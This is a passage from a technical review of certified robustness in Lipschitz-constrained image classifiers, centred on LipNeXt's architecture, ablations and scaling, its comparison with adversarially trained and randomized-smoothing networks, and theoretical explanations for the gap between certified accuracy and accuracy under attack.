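| 0.25 to 1 | A⁴/24 |
| 1 or more | full exponential |

The A in the example has a size of 0.14, so the series would stop after A³/6, and leaving out the later terms would shrink vectors by about 0.0004%. SOC needs more terms of the same series because its A encodes the layer's whole weight matrix instead of one small change. According to Hu and colleagues, LipNeXt's updates need at most five extra matrix multiplications.

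The small errors from truncation would add up over thousands of steps, so LipNeXt replaces every weight matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after each pass through the training images. This takes a singular value decomposition, which is slow but runs only once per pass.

A further correction adapts Lookahead, which steadies training by regularly moving the weights back to the midpoint between their current values and those from several steps earlier. The midpoint of two orthogonal matrices is usually not orthogonal. For example, averaging the identity and a rotation by 90° gives a matrix that shrinks every vector to 71% of its length. LipNeXt instead adds up the small matrices A from the intervening steps, halves the sum, and multiplies the older weights by the exponential of the result. In the example, this gives a rotation by 45°.

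### Shifts in place of convolutions

A network must also combine information from different places in the image. LipNeXt does this by shifting some channels of the feature map by one position. By default, a sixteenth of the channels move in each direction (up, down, left and right), and the other three quarters stay in place. Values that leave the map on one side re-enter on the opposite side. A shift only rearranges values, so it preserves length exactly and has no weights to learn.

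Hu and colleagues justify the shifts with a theorem about convolutions that treat each channel separately and wrap around at the edges. According to the theorem, such a convolution preserves all distances only if its kernel has a single nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1, which makes the convolution a shift, possibly with a change of sign.

The proof shows that the squares of the kernel's entries sum to 1 and that the entries sum to 1 or −1, but then assumes without justification that all nonzero entries are equal. The kernel (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) meets both conditions with unequal entries. On an image three pixels wide, this kernel preserves every distance, so the theorem fails when the kernel is as wide as the image.

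A short argument proves the theorem for smaller kernels. If a convolution preserves length, shifted copies of its kernel must be perpendicular to each other. But if a one-dimensional kernel has several nonzero entries, we can shift a copy until its first nonzero entry lies on the last nonzero entry of the original. No other nonzero entries overlap, so the dot product is nonzero and the copies are not perpendicular. The same argument works in two dimensions if the feature map is almost twice as wide and high as the kernel, so that the copies cannot also overlap around the edge. On a 16 by 16 feature map, this covers kernels up to 8 by 8.

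The theorem does not apply to convolutions that mix channels, such as those in BRONet, which can preserve length with much richer kernels. LipNeXt mixes channels with orthogonal matrices before and after the shift. One block computes

Z = σ(M Rᵀ S(R(X + p)) + b)

Here X is the feature map, S is the shift, R and M are learned orthogonal matrices, b is a learned offset for each channel, and σ is the activation. The matrix R lets successive blocks shift different combinations of channels. The steps from R to Rᵀ are equivalent to an orthogonal convolution over each position and its four neighbours, but need no Fourier transform or stored kernel.

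The term p is a learned value for each position that encodes its location in the image. Without it, a network that wraps around at the edges cannot easily distinguish the middle of the map from its border. Padding with zeros would mark the border but lose the values that the shift pushes off the edge. Adding the same p to every input does not change the distances between them, so the certificate still holds.

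### Activation and pooling

LipNeXt's activation, β-Abs, takes the absolute value of a share β of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged. With β = 0.5, it is MaxMin in rotated coordinates. Rotating a pair (x, y) by 45° gives the difference x − y and the sum x + y, each divided by √2. Taking the absolute value of the difference and rotating back gives the larger and smaller of x and y, which is MaxMin's output. The neighbouring orthogonal matrices can learn this rotation, so the two activations are equally expressive. The advantage of β-Abs is that developers can choose how nonlinear the network is, and it runs efficiently on graphics processors.

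After the last block, L2 pooling reduces each channel to one number, the square root of the sum of its squared values over all positions. This step is 1-Lipschitz because the lengths of two vectors cannot differ by more than the distance between them. It also preserves the length of the feature map, whereas averaging over 256 positions would shrink even a uniform map to a sixteenth of its length. LipNeXt has no counterpart to the eight large dense layers that helped CHORD LiResNet so much on CIFAR-10.

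### Which parts of LipNeXt matter

Hu and colleagues tested these choices on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with the network of 256 million parameters, trained on real images. Each row below changes the full design in the way stated:

| Change | CIFAR-10 clean | 36/255 | 108/255 | CIFAR-100 at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 73.2 | 43.3 | 44.1 |
| No return to the nearest orthogonal matrix | 84.8 | 72.3 | 42.0 | 43.3 |
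| No Lookahead | 84.4 | 72.4 | 42.7 | 43.5 |
| No shift | 62.2 | 53.6 | 32.2 | 32.0 |
| Shift every channel | 79.0 | 67.4 | 38.3 | 39.1 |
| No position values | 84.3 | 72.1 | – | 43.2 |
| Zero padding | 84.6 | 72.6 | – | 43.7 |
| Zero padding, no position values | 84.5 | 72.4 | – | 43.5 |
| MaxMin | 84.4 | 72.7 | 42.6 | 43.5 |
| β = 0.5 instead of 0.75 | 84.6 | 72.9 | 42.9 | 43.8 |
| β = 1 | 84.3 | 72.5 | 42.3 | 43.2 |

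Only the shift has a large effect. Removing it lowers certified accuracy at 36/255 on CIFAR-10 by 19.6 points, because the blocks can no longer combine information from different positions. Shifting every channel lowers it by 5.8 points. Hu and colleagues suspect that the network then loses information about the features' original positions.

Each of the other changes lowers certified accuracy by 0.3 to 1.1 points at 36/255 on CIFAR-10, where the sampling error of one result is about 0.44 points. The pattern is the same on CIFAR-100, which makes it more credible. The evidence for some of the explanations is thin. For example, without position values, zero padding is only 0.3 points better than wrap-around padding on each dataset, yet Hu and colleagues consider it confirmed that zero padding helps only by marking positions.

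None of these tests covers ImageNet, and none replaces the direct updates with an older method such as Cayley, or the shifts with orthogonal convolutions, in a network of the same size. It is therefore unclear how much LipNeXt's design contributes to its lead on ImageNet beyond making a very large network practical to train.

### Returns from width and depth

To study the effect of size, Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt on a random subset of 400 ImageNet classes and certified it at radius 1. A network with L blocks and C channels has about 2LC² parameters, since each block holds two C × C matrices. Doubling the depth or widening by a factor of 1.41 therefore doubles the number of parameters. The table compares widening at a fixed 32 blocks with deepening at a fixed 2,048 channels, for networks of equal size.

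| Parameters (millions) | Channels | Clean | Certified | Blocks | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | 1,024 | 40.5 | 22.9 | 8 | 30.7 | 22.4 |
| about 135 | 1,456 | 43.5 | 24.5 | 16 | 43.5 | 24.7 |
| 268 | 2,048 | 45.8 | 26.2 | 32 | 45.8 | 26.2 |
| 537 | 2,896 | 48.5 | 28.2 | 64 | 47.0 | 26.9 |
| 1,074 | 4,096 | 51.7 | 30.0 | 128 | 47.5 | 26.8 |

(The clean accuracy of 30.7% for eight blocks fits neither trend and may be a misprint.)

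Widening raised certified accuracy by 7.1 points over four doublings of the parameter count, or about 1.8 points per doubling. The individual gains were 1.6, 1.7, 2.0 and 1.8 points, with no sign of saturation in this range. Deepening raised it by 2.3, 1.5 and 0.7 points, then lowered it by 0.1. Going from 32 to 128 blocks therefore gained 0.6 points, or 0.3 per doubling.

The result for depth is less certain than it looks, because the paper gives two results for the same network, which has 128 blocks and 2,048 channels. Its certified accuracy is 26.8% in the depth comparison but 28.9% in a separate comparison of networks with about a billion parameters, and its clean accuracy is 47.5% in the first and 50.1% in the second. Sampling error cannot explain the difference, since it is only about 0.3 points with 20,000 validation images in 400 classes. If the higher figure is right, going from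 32 to 128 blocks raised certified accuracy by 2.7 points, and depth had not saturated either. Widening the network still raised it more, by 3.8 points for the same increase in parameters.

That separate comparison varied the shape of the network at a fixed size:

| Blocks | Channels | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8,192 | 49.5 | 28.6 |
| 16 | 5,792 | 50.4 | 29.2 |
| 32 | 4,096 | 51.7 | 30.0 |
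| 64 | 2,896 | 51.2 | 29.6 |
| 128 | 2,048 | 50.1 | 28.9 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that 32 blocks are best, but the lead over 64 blocks is only 0.4 points, and all five shapes are within 1.4 points of each other. At this size, shape matters less than doubling the parameters once by widening the network.

The gains are smaller on the full dataset. Increasing LipNeXt from 1 to 2 billion parameters raised certified accuracy by 1.3 points at radius 1 and by 0.9 points at 36/255. If each further doubling added 1.3 points at radius 1, reaching 30% would take about six more doublings, or more than 100 billion parameters. BRONet gained 3.1 points at 36/255 from 2 million generated images, which is more than three doublings of LipNeXt would add at 0.9 points each. Hu and colleagues did not train LipNeXt with generated images on ImageNet, which may have been an easier way to improve it.

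The number of classes still affects certified accuracy at this scale. The network with 1 billion parameters certified 30.0% of the images at radius 1 with 400 classes, but 21.1% with all 1,000. This loss of 8.9 points is as large as the gain from doubling the network's size five times by widening it.

### Training time and numerical precision

Hu and colleagues timed one pass through the ImageNet training images on a machine with eight H100 graphics processors:

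| Network | Parameters (millions) | Minutes per pass |
|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 | 5.3 |
| BRONet | 86 | 10.5 |
| LipNeXt | 1,000 | 8.9 |
| LipNeXt | 2,000 | 17.8 |

The smaller LipNeXt has nearly 12 times as many parameters as BRONet but takes 15% less time. The larger LipNeXt was trained on two machines, so its time is converted to the equivalent for one. LiResNet was trained for 400 passes over ImageNet. On one machine, that many passes would take about five days for the larger LipNeXt, three days for BRONet and a day and a half for LiResNet.

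Much of LipNeXt's speed comes from training in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that current graphics processors handle much faster than 32-bit numbers. When Hu and colleagues tried bfloat16 with LiResNet, its calculations occasionally overflowed, so they had to use 32 bits. BRONet's Fourier transforms need complex numbers, which common software stores in 64 bits each. LipNeXt needs only matrix multiplications and shifts, which work well in 16 bits, but rounding at this precision raises doubts about whether its certificates are strictly valid.

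## How far certified accuracy lies below accuracy under attack

For a single network, the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack is the share of images that it classifies correctly under attack but that are not certified. When the two accuracies come from different networks, the gap also includes a real difference in robustness, so the two comparisons need separate figures. Clean accuracy also needs its own comparison, because a robust network can still misclassify too many images to be useful.

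### PGD and AutoAttack

Most strong attacks on image classifiers build on projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker changes the image slightly in the direction that raises the network's loss fastest, moves it back if it has gone beyond the permitted distance, and repeats. PGD-50 takes 50 such steps. With a badly chosen step size or loss, the search can miss a harmful perturbation, making the network look more robust than it is.

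AutoAttack reduces this risk by combining four attacks, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail. *LipShiFT* (2025), a paper on a certified vision transformer, describes two of them as versions of PGD that need no step size from the user. A third searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the network's outputs. According to *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), this makes it unlikely that a network passes AutoAttack only because its gradients are misleading.

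### Certificates and attacks on the same network

Lai and colleagues ran AutoAttack on BRONet-M, the smaller version of BRONet. The distance in the last column is in percentage points.

| Test images | Radius | Certified | Under attack | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 69.9 | 76.1 | 6.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 72/255 | 55.3 | 69.7 | 14.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 | 40.4 | 62.6 | 22.2 |
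| CIFAR-100 | 36/255 | 40.0 | 47.3 | 7.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 72/255 | 28.7 | 41.0 | 12.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 108/255 | 19.4 | 35.5 | 16.1 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 36/255 | 29.2 | 36.3 | 7.1 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 72/255 | 19.7 | 31.7 | 12.0 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 108/255 | 12.3 | 27.5 | 15.2 |

The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack grows with the radius because certified accuracy falls about twice as fast. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy falls 29.5 points between radii of 36/255 and 108/255, while accuracy under attack falls 13.5. At 108/255, certified accuracy is 40.4% and accuracy under attack is 62.6%, so true robust accuracy could be anything in that range. More than a third of the images on which AutoAttack failed at that radius have no certificate.

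Comparing different radii gives a steadier measure. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack at 72/255 leaves 69.7% of the images correctly classified, almost exactly the share that the network certifies at 36/255. At 108/255, it leaves 62.6%, which the certified accuracy reaches at about 54/255 if it falls in a straight line between the published radii. AutoAttack therefore has to go about twice as far as the certificate to remove the same share of images. The factor is also about 2 on CIFAR-100 and about 2.5 on Tiny-ImageNet, at all three radii. (These factors compare shares of the test set, so the factor for a single image may be quite different.)

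At a radius of 36/255, certified accuracy was further below accuracy under attack in older networks. In the 2021 results by Huang and colleagues, the gap was 14.5 percentage points for GloRo with ReLU and 9.7 for Local-Lip with MaxMin. Stronger attacks may account for part of the decrease since then.

A network can have certified accuracy close to its accuracy under attack and still misclassify many images. Lai and colleagues also list results for interval bound propagation, which passes a range of possible values through the network instead of a single image. It certifies against a different threat, in which every colour value may change by up to 8/255. One CIFAR-10 network of this kind has an accuracy of 35.4% under attack and a certified accuracy of 35.3%, which leaves the robustness of about 0.1% of images undecided. Its clean accuracy is only 48.9%.

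### Adversarially trained networks at radius 0.5

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack to compare robust networks under the same conditions. One of its tracks covers CIFAR-10 at a Euclidean radius of 0.5. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports a mean accuracy under attack of 76.4% for the 20 adversarially trained networks in this track, which date from 2019 to 2024. The leading networks score higher, so certified accuracy lies further below them than below the mean.

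The closest radius to 0.5 at which Lipschitz papers usually report results is 108/255, or 0.424. The largest LipNeXt network certifies 55.8% of the test images at that radius, which is 20.6 points below the RobustBench mean. The comparison favours LipNeXt because its radius is smaller. Hu and colleagues give no result for 0.5, but LipNeXt's certified accuracy falls almost in a straight line from 36/255 to 108/255. The last column of the next table gives values at 0.5, calculated by extending the lines between 72/255 and 108/255, so all of them except the RobustBench mean are estimates.

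| Network | Measure | At 108/255 | At 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt, 512 million parameters | certified | 55.8 | about 49 |
| BRONet-M | certified | 40.4 | about 32 |
| BRONet-M | under attack | 62.6 | about 59 |
| RobustBench networks, mean | under attack | – | 76.4 |

At the same radius, LipNeXt's certified accuracy is about 27 points below the mean accuracy of adversarially trained networks under attack. BRONet-M's is about 44 points below. About 26 of those points are the difference between BRONet-M's certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack, and the other 18 are the difference between its accuracy under attack and the adversarially trained networks' mean under the same kind of attack. The 18 points don't isolate the effect of the Lipschitz constraint, because the networks also differ in size and training images.

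Hu and colleagues report no attack on LipNeXt, so its 27-point gap cannot be divided in the same way. If AutoAttack again needed perturbations twice the certified radius to succeed, LipNeXt's accuracy under attack at 0.5 would equal its certified accuracy at 0.25, which is about 72%. That would be less than 5 points below the RobustBench mean, and undecided images would make up most of the gap. This is a guess based on a much smaller network with a different design, but running AutoAttack on LipNeXt would test it.

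### The 74% result and its different threat

Brau and colleagues give 74% as the best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, citing *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). That figure is for attacks that may change every colour value by up to 8/255, so it is not comparable with LipNeXt's 55.8%, which is for a different threat.

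Moving all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a perturbation with a Euclidean length of

8/255 × √3,072 ≈ 1.74

which is about four times 108/255. However, the Euclidean threat at 108/255 allows some changes that the other forbids, such as moving a single value by 100 steps. Neither threat contains the other, so a result for one cannot stand in for a result for the other.

BRONet's accuracy under attack depends heavily on the threat. Its larger version certifies 42.5% of the test images at a Euclidean radius of 108/255. When AutoAttack could change every value by up to 2/255, which allows a Euclidean length of up to 111/255, Lai and colleagues measured an accuracy of 68.8%. With a limit of 8/255 per value, accuracy was only 21.0%. This is the figure to compare with the 74%, although Lai and colleagues did not design BRONet for this threat. The most robust network in Bunzel's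 data has since reached 75.3%, with a clean accuracy of 93.6%.

Bartoldson and colleagues' result is more useful here as evidence of how much computation adversarial training takes. According to Brau and colleagues, the network with 74% accuracy under attack learned from 300 million different generated images and needed more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a formula for how accuracy under attack grows with computation, which levels off at about 90%. Reaching that plateau would take on the order of 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many, so accuracy would rise by an average of less than 2 percentage points for every tenfold increase in computation.

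This prediction is uncertain because it extends far beyond the measured range, and new methods could change the formula. But it suggests that adversarial training, too, needs steeply increasing resources to keep improving. Bartoldson and colleagues also used far more data than was used for any certified result. Lai and colleagues used 4 million generated images for CIFAR-10, and Bartoldson and colleagues used about 75 times as many.

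### Whether better attacks could remove the distance

Part of the gap may reflect weak attacks and disappear as attacks improve, just as the apparent robustness of many defences did in 2018.

*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a paper on faster adversarial training, gives an example of how far measured accuracy can fall under a stronger attack. With a limit of 8/255 per value, one of its training methods produced a CIFAR-10 accuracy of 51.3% under PGD-50 but 42.4% under AutoAttack, a drop of 8.9 points. A simpler method, which trains against a single-step attack, had an accuracy of 0.00% under AutoAttack at 10/255. Networks that fail in this way can keep a high clean accuracy, so the failure is easy to miss without a strong attack.

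To close the gap at radius 0.5, the mean accuracy of the 20 RobustBench networks would have to fall by about 27 points, three times the 8.9-point drop from PGD-50 to AutoAttack. The leaderboard's scores already reflect that drop because they come from AutoAttack. RobustBench also restricts defences that only make particular attacks fail, and it invites researchers to submit better attacks. A further drop of a few points is plausible, but it would close only a small part of the gap. The comparison with the 8.9-point drop is indirect, because that figure is for one training method and a different threat model. A better test would track the leading networks' scores from one generation of attacks to the next.

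A better attack could also lower the accuracy under attack of Lipschitz networks, but not below their certified accuracy. Adversarially trained networks have no comparable lower limit, so someone who needs a guarantee can't rely on any of the 76.4%, even if most of it is likely to survive future attacks.

### ImageNet and randomized smoothing

RobustBench has no matching figure for adversarially trained networks on ImageNet. Its ImageNet track limits the change in each colour value to 4/255, and Bunzel lists no Euclidean track for this dataset. The track's mean accuracy under attack, 46.7%, is not a substitute, because the two kinds of limit allow different perturbations. A Euclidean perturbation of length 36/255 can change a single colour value by 36/255, nine times the track's limit. The track also allows every value of a 224 by 224 image to change by 4/255, which gives a Euclidean length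 of 6.1, far beyond radius 1.

Randomized smoothing can serve as a reference instead, because its developers do report results at a Euclidean radius of 1. Salman, Li and colleagues (2019) combined it with adversarial training. Two 2022 papers, *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* by Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues and *DensePure* by Xiao, Chen and colleagues, used diffusion models to remove the added noise before classifying the image. The table gives certified accuracy at radius 1.

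| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothing with adversarial training, 2019 | 40 | 45 |
| Smoothing with a diffusion model, Carlini and colleagues | 35.5 | 54.3 |
| Smoothing with a diffusion model, DensePure | 37.4 | 67.0 |
| CHORD LiResNet | 35.1 | – |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | – | 22.4 |

Smoothing's guarantees hold only with high probability and cost far more to compute than Lipschitz certificates.

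On CIFAR-10, the deterministic result is within 5 points of the best smoothing result in the table. On ImageNet, it is 23 to 45 points behind, even though a radius of 1 allows only a seventh as much change per colour value as on CIFAR-10. According to Hu and colleagues, most tests of smoothing use at most 1,000 images, so a result of 67% has a standard error of at least 1.5 points. An error of that size is much too small to affect the comparison.

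The smoothing results also show that high certified accuracy at radius 1 is possible on ImageNet. DensePure reaches 67.0%, which is higher than LipNeXt's clean accuracy of 41.0% for the same radius, so LipNeXt could not match it even if it certified every image it classifies correctly.

### Clean accuracy

Bunzel also collected the clean accuracy of ordinary networks, which have neither a Lipschitz constraint nor adversarial training. In the next table, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks come from the track at Euclidean radius 0.5, and the ImageNet ones come from the track with a limit of 4/255 per value.

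| Networks | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt, real images | 85.0 | 57.0 |
| LipNeXt, with generated images | 92.7 | – |
| Adversarially trained, mean | 91.8 | 73.1 |
| Adversarially trained, mean of the ten most robust | 93.8 | 77.9 |
| Adversarially trained, highest clean accuracy | 95.7 | 81.5 |
| Ordinary, median | 98.9 | 82.6 |
| Ordinary, best | 99.5 | 91.0 |

(The ImageNet figure for LipNeXt is for the network that Hu and colleagues trained for 36/255.)

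On CIFAR-10, LipNeXt trained with generated images has slightly higher clean accuracy than the average adversarially trained network, but it is 1.1 points below the mean of the ten most robust and 6.8 points below the best ordinary network. With 512 million parameters, it is about level with an ordinary ResNet-18, a fairly small network by current standards, which reaches 93.0%. Without generated images, LipNeXt's clean accuracy is 8 points below the ResNet-18's.

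The best ordinary results are a demanding standard because they include networks pretrained on huge collections of other images. Bunzel also compared each adversarially trained network with an ordinary one of the same or a similar architecture. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by an average of 3.5 points, or 4.0 points when he counted only pairs with the same architecture. On ImageNet, the average loss was 8.5 points. The LipNeXt paper does not compare its network with an unconstrained version, so it is unclear how much of the 6.8-point deficit comes from the Lipschitz constraint.

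On ImageNet, clean accuracy is a much larger problem. LipNeXt's clean accuracy is 16 points below that of the average adversarially trained network, 21 below the ten most robust and 26 below the median ordinary network. The version for radius 1 is another 16 points lower, at 41.0%. The adversarially trained networks keep their clean accuracy even though their training allows perturbations with a Euclidean length of up to 6.1 at the usual resolution.

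## Explanations for the remaining gap

Researchers have offered three main explanations for the low certified accuracy of Lipschitz networks. The certificate may be too loose, the networks may be too small, or images of different classes may lie too close together. Any of these would lower certified accuracy on training images as well as test images. A loose bound leaves images uncertified whether or not the network has trained on them, a network that is too small cannot fit its training set, and no classifier can certify both of two images with different labels if their certified regions would overlap.

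Training results on CIFAR-10 are evidence against all three as complete explanations. Prach and Lampert's CPL network certified 93% of the training images at 36/255 but only 62% of the test images. However, this network's certified accuracy is well below the record, and none of the ImageNet results above includes certified accuracy on training images. Good training results also do not rule out weaker versions of the looseness and capacity explanations.

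### A loose certificate

The certified radius is the margin divided by a single Lipschitz constant, which must hold everywhere. Wherever the scores change more slowly than this constant allows, the certified radius is smaller than the true distance to the decision boundary, the set of inputs where the predicted class changes.

Suppose images lie on a line with the decision boundary at 0, and a single score is positive for one class and negative for the other. The score f(x) = x has a slope of 1 everywhere, so an image at 0.5 has a score and a certified radius of 0.5, which equals its distance from the boundary. Another score, g, has a slope of 0.2 within a distance of 1 from the boundary and a slope of 1 further out. It makes the same predictions as f and has the same Lipschitz constant, but it gives the image at 0.5 a score of only 0.1. The image therefore can't be certified at the test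 radius of 36/255, or about 0.141. A local Lipschitz constant, which covers only inputs within the test radius of the image, would be 0.2 and would easily certify it.

The certificate is exact if the score equals the signed distance to the decision boundary. Leino (2023), in *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification*, proved that for any boundary a Lipschitz function can produce, some Lipschitz function with that boundary achieves exact certification. Using one global Lipschitz constant therefore does not prevent exact certification in principle.

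The obstacle is that networks with ReLU or MaxMin are piecewise linear, so their curves of constant score consist of straight pieces. For a given radius, the certificate accepts exactly the points beyond one of these curves. But the points at a fixed distance from a corner of the decision boundary form an arc, which straight pieces cannot match exactly.

Leino illustrates this with the score max(x₁, x₂), which has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and a boundary with a right-angled corner at the origin. The point (0.1, 0.1) has a score of 0.1, so its certified radius is 0.1. The nearest boundary point is the corner, 0.1414 away, so the prediction is just robust at 36/255 (about 0.1412), but the certified radius is too small to show this. If d half-spaces meet at right angles, the certificate can understate the distance by a factor of √d, which is 10 for d = 100.

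The problem also affects more of the space in higher dimensions. The certificate rejects every point in the cube that lies next to the corner and has sides equal to the test radius. By Leino's volume formula, 79% of these points are actually too close to the boundary in two dimensions, but only 0.25% are in ten dimensions.

Additional neurons can round off the level curves. Leino trained networks on synthetic points arranged around a two-dimensional corner. Two hidden neurons are enough to represent an ideal boundary, but only a network with 200 hidden neurons certified nearly all the points. The smaller networks learned a less sharp corner rather than the ideal boundary, which would have left robust points uncertified. A loose certificate can therefore cause underfitting during training, which an attack on the finished network would not reveal.

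Certificates can also be loose on new images despite good training results. Rounding a network's level curves helps during training only where training images lie near a corner, so a test image near a different corner may be robust and still get no certificate. Comparing certificates with attacks on both training and test images would show how often this happens.

### Training against the global bound

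*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021), the GloRo paper, contains the best reply to the looseness argument. It proves that if local Lipschitz constants certify a finite set of images, there is another classifier that makes the same predictions on those images and certifies them all with one global constant.

In the proof, two images with different predictions must be more than 2ε apart if both are robust within ε, because otherwise their midpoint would belong to both classes. The proof then divides the space into cells, each containing the points closest to one of the images. The new score is the distance to the nearest wall between cells with different labels, positive for one class and negative for the other. Its slope is 1 almost everywhere, and every image is more than ε from such a wall, so the global Lipschitz constant certifies each image within ε.

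Leino and colleagues acknowledge that training may not find this classifier. GloRo's loss encourages it by penalising unnecessary steepness anywhere in the network, but the slopes in their trained networks were still far from even. The local Lipschitz constants they could find were only 6% to 35% of the computed global bound. However, Local-Lip, which uses local bounds, was only 2.3 points ahead of GloRo when both used MaxMin. Uneven slopes near the images therefore do not seem to prevent many certificates at 36/255, at least in networks trained to have a small global bound.

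AutoAttack needed about twice the certified radius to succeed on BRONet-M, so the certified radius may be well below the true robust radius. But even a perfect certificate could not raise the network's certified accuracy above its accuracy under attack. For this trained network, looseness in the certificate therefore explains at most 6.2 of the 30.1 points between certified accuracy and 100% at a radius of 36/255, and at most 22.2 of the 59.6 points at 108/255.

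Leino proposes smooth activations as a remedy, provided they preserve gradients as MaxMin does. He suggests that randomized smoothing may do well partly because averaging over noise rounds off the corners. BRONet and LipNeXt use piecewise linear activations, so their results do not test this proposal.

### The law of robustness

*A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) gives the main theoretical argument for larger networks. Its theorem shows that fitting noisy data with a smooth function can require about d times as many parameters as fitting the data with any function, where d is the number of input values.

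The theorem considers n training examples with labels between −1 and 1, and a family of functions with p parameters. It makes three assumptions:

- The parameters have bounded size, and a small change in them has a limited effect on the function.
- The labels contain noise with an average variance σ² above zero, which the inputs cannot predict.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any function with a small Lipschitz constant stays close to its average on almost all inputs. High-dimensional Gaussian distributions and uniform distributions on spheres have this property, and the theorem also covers mixtures of such distributions.

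With high probability, every function in the family whose mean squared training error is at most σ² − ε then satisfies

Lip(f) ≥ c · (ε/σ) · √(nd/p)

where c hides constants and logarithmic factors. Keeping the Lipschitz constant near 1 therefore requires p to be about nd, whereas about n parameters are usually enough to fit n labels.

The proof uses a union bound over functions. Under isoperimetry, a single function with Lipschitz constant L fits n random labels with probability at most roughly exp(−nd/L²). A family with p parameters contains roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions, again ignoring logarithmic factors. The probability that any of them fits is therefore at most exp(p − nd/L²), which is tiny unless p is at least about nd/L².

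For CIFAR-10, nd is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million. This is between the sizes of the two LipNeXt networks trained on real images, but the match means little because nd depends heavily on how dimension is measured. Bubeck and Sellke hope the law also holds with an effective dimension that reflects how closely related the pixels are. With Prach and Lampert's estimate of 28 for this dimension, nd falls to 1.4 million.

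The scale of the images matters even more. The requirement of nd parameters assumes that images are scaled to be about 1 apart, but a typical CIFAR-10 image is about 9 away from its nearest training image. A score that ranges from −1 to 1 can have a slope of about 7 and still certify a radius of 36/255. After rescaling, this slope corresponds to L = 64, so the required number of parameters, nd/L², is only about 38,000, even with all 3,072 dimensions. This rough estimate ignores the constants, but it shows that the theorem is no reason to think current CIFAR-10 networks are too small.

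Bubeck and Sellke suggest, in a discussion they call highly speculative, that ImageNet needs a model with at least 10 to 100 billion parameters. They count 14 million images, but the usual training set has about a tenth as many, which lowers the minimum to 1 to 10 billion. The larger LipNeXt is within that range. Bubeck and Sellke also cite an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet's effective dimension, which would lower the minimum further, to about 50 million. The steady gains from widening LipNeXt are better evidence than these estimates that capacity limits certified accuracy on ImageNet.

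The theorem's assumptions are also open to challenge. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) argues that about n parameters may be enough for smooth fitting when the inputs do not satisfy isoperimetry. The original result is for squared error, but according to *Does Order Matter* (2026), later work extended such laws to common classification losses.

None of these results predicts test accuracy. The theorem relates training error to the Lipschitz constant, and Bubeck and Sellke describe the connection with robust test accuracy as an open problem. A network with nd parameters may not find a smooth fit, and a smooth fit may not work on new images. But a smaller network might do well on new images by never fitting the noise, and Bubeck and Sellke point out that stopping training early could avoid the law's requirement in this way.

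### What 1-Lipschitz networks can represent

Network size aside, the Lipschitz constraint itself does not exclude any reasonable decision boundary. Béthune and colleagues proved that for every two-class classifier whose regions are closed sets, some 1-Lipschitz function makes the same predictions and has a slope of 1 almost everywhere. They also trained a 1-Lipschitz network to reproduce the distance to a Koch snowflake, a jagged curve that approaches a fractal.

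A suitable function is useful only if the network can compute it. Anil, Lucas and Grosse proved in 2019 that networks with bounded weights can approximate any Lipschitz function if they use GroupSort, an activation that sorts values within groups. MaxMin is the version with groups of two. The proof relies on two properties. First, for any two such networks, another such network can compute the maximum or minimum of their outputs. Second, for any two points, some such network takes any pair of values there that the Lipschitz constraint allows.

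However, Brau and colleagues note that this proof measures distance by the largest change in any input value and does not carry over directly to Euclidean distance. The 2023 N-activation paper found that, in the Euclidean case, networks with MaxMin cannot represent some 1-Lipschitz functions of even a single variable. It therefore proposed an activation that rises, falls and rises again, and proved that this activation is more expressive.

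Residual blocks are another way around the limits of simple activations. According to Brau and colleagues, *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb, 2025) proves that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded, closed set. This helps explain why CPL and SLL can work well without MaxMin.

These approximation theorems cover networks with a single output, but a CIFAR-10 classifier has ten. They also allow networks of any size, so they cannot show whether 50 million or 500 million parameters are enough. Certified training accuracy is a more direct test of capacity. If large networks still failed to certify their training images after long training, that would support the capacity explanation. Prach and Lampert found that large networks do certify CIFAR-10's 50,000 real training images after long training. A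 training set with millions of generated images may still require larger networks.

### How far apart the classes are

Robustness and accuracy would conflict if photographs of different classes were nearly identical. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, looked for such conflicts by finding each image's nearest neighbour with a different label. They measured distance by the largest difference in any colour value:

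| Dataset | Smallest distance from test to training set | Smallest distance within training set | Usual attack limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |

(The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, which uses a subset of the ImageNet classes, leave out a few duplicates and very noisy images.)

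All these distances are more than twice the attack limit, so an attacker cannot turn two images with different labels into the same image.

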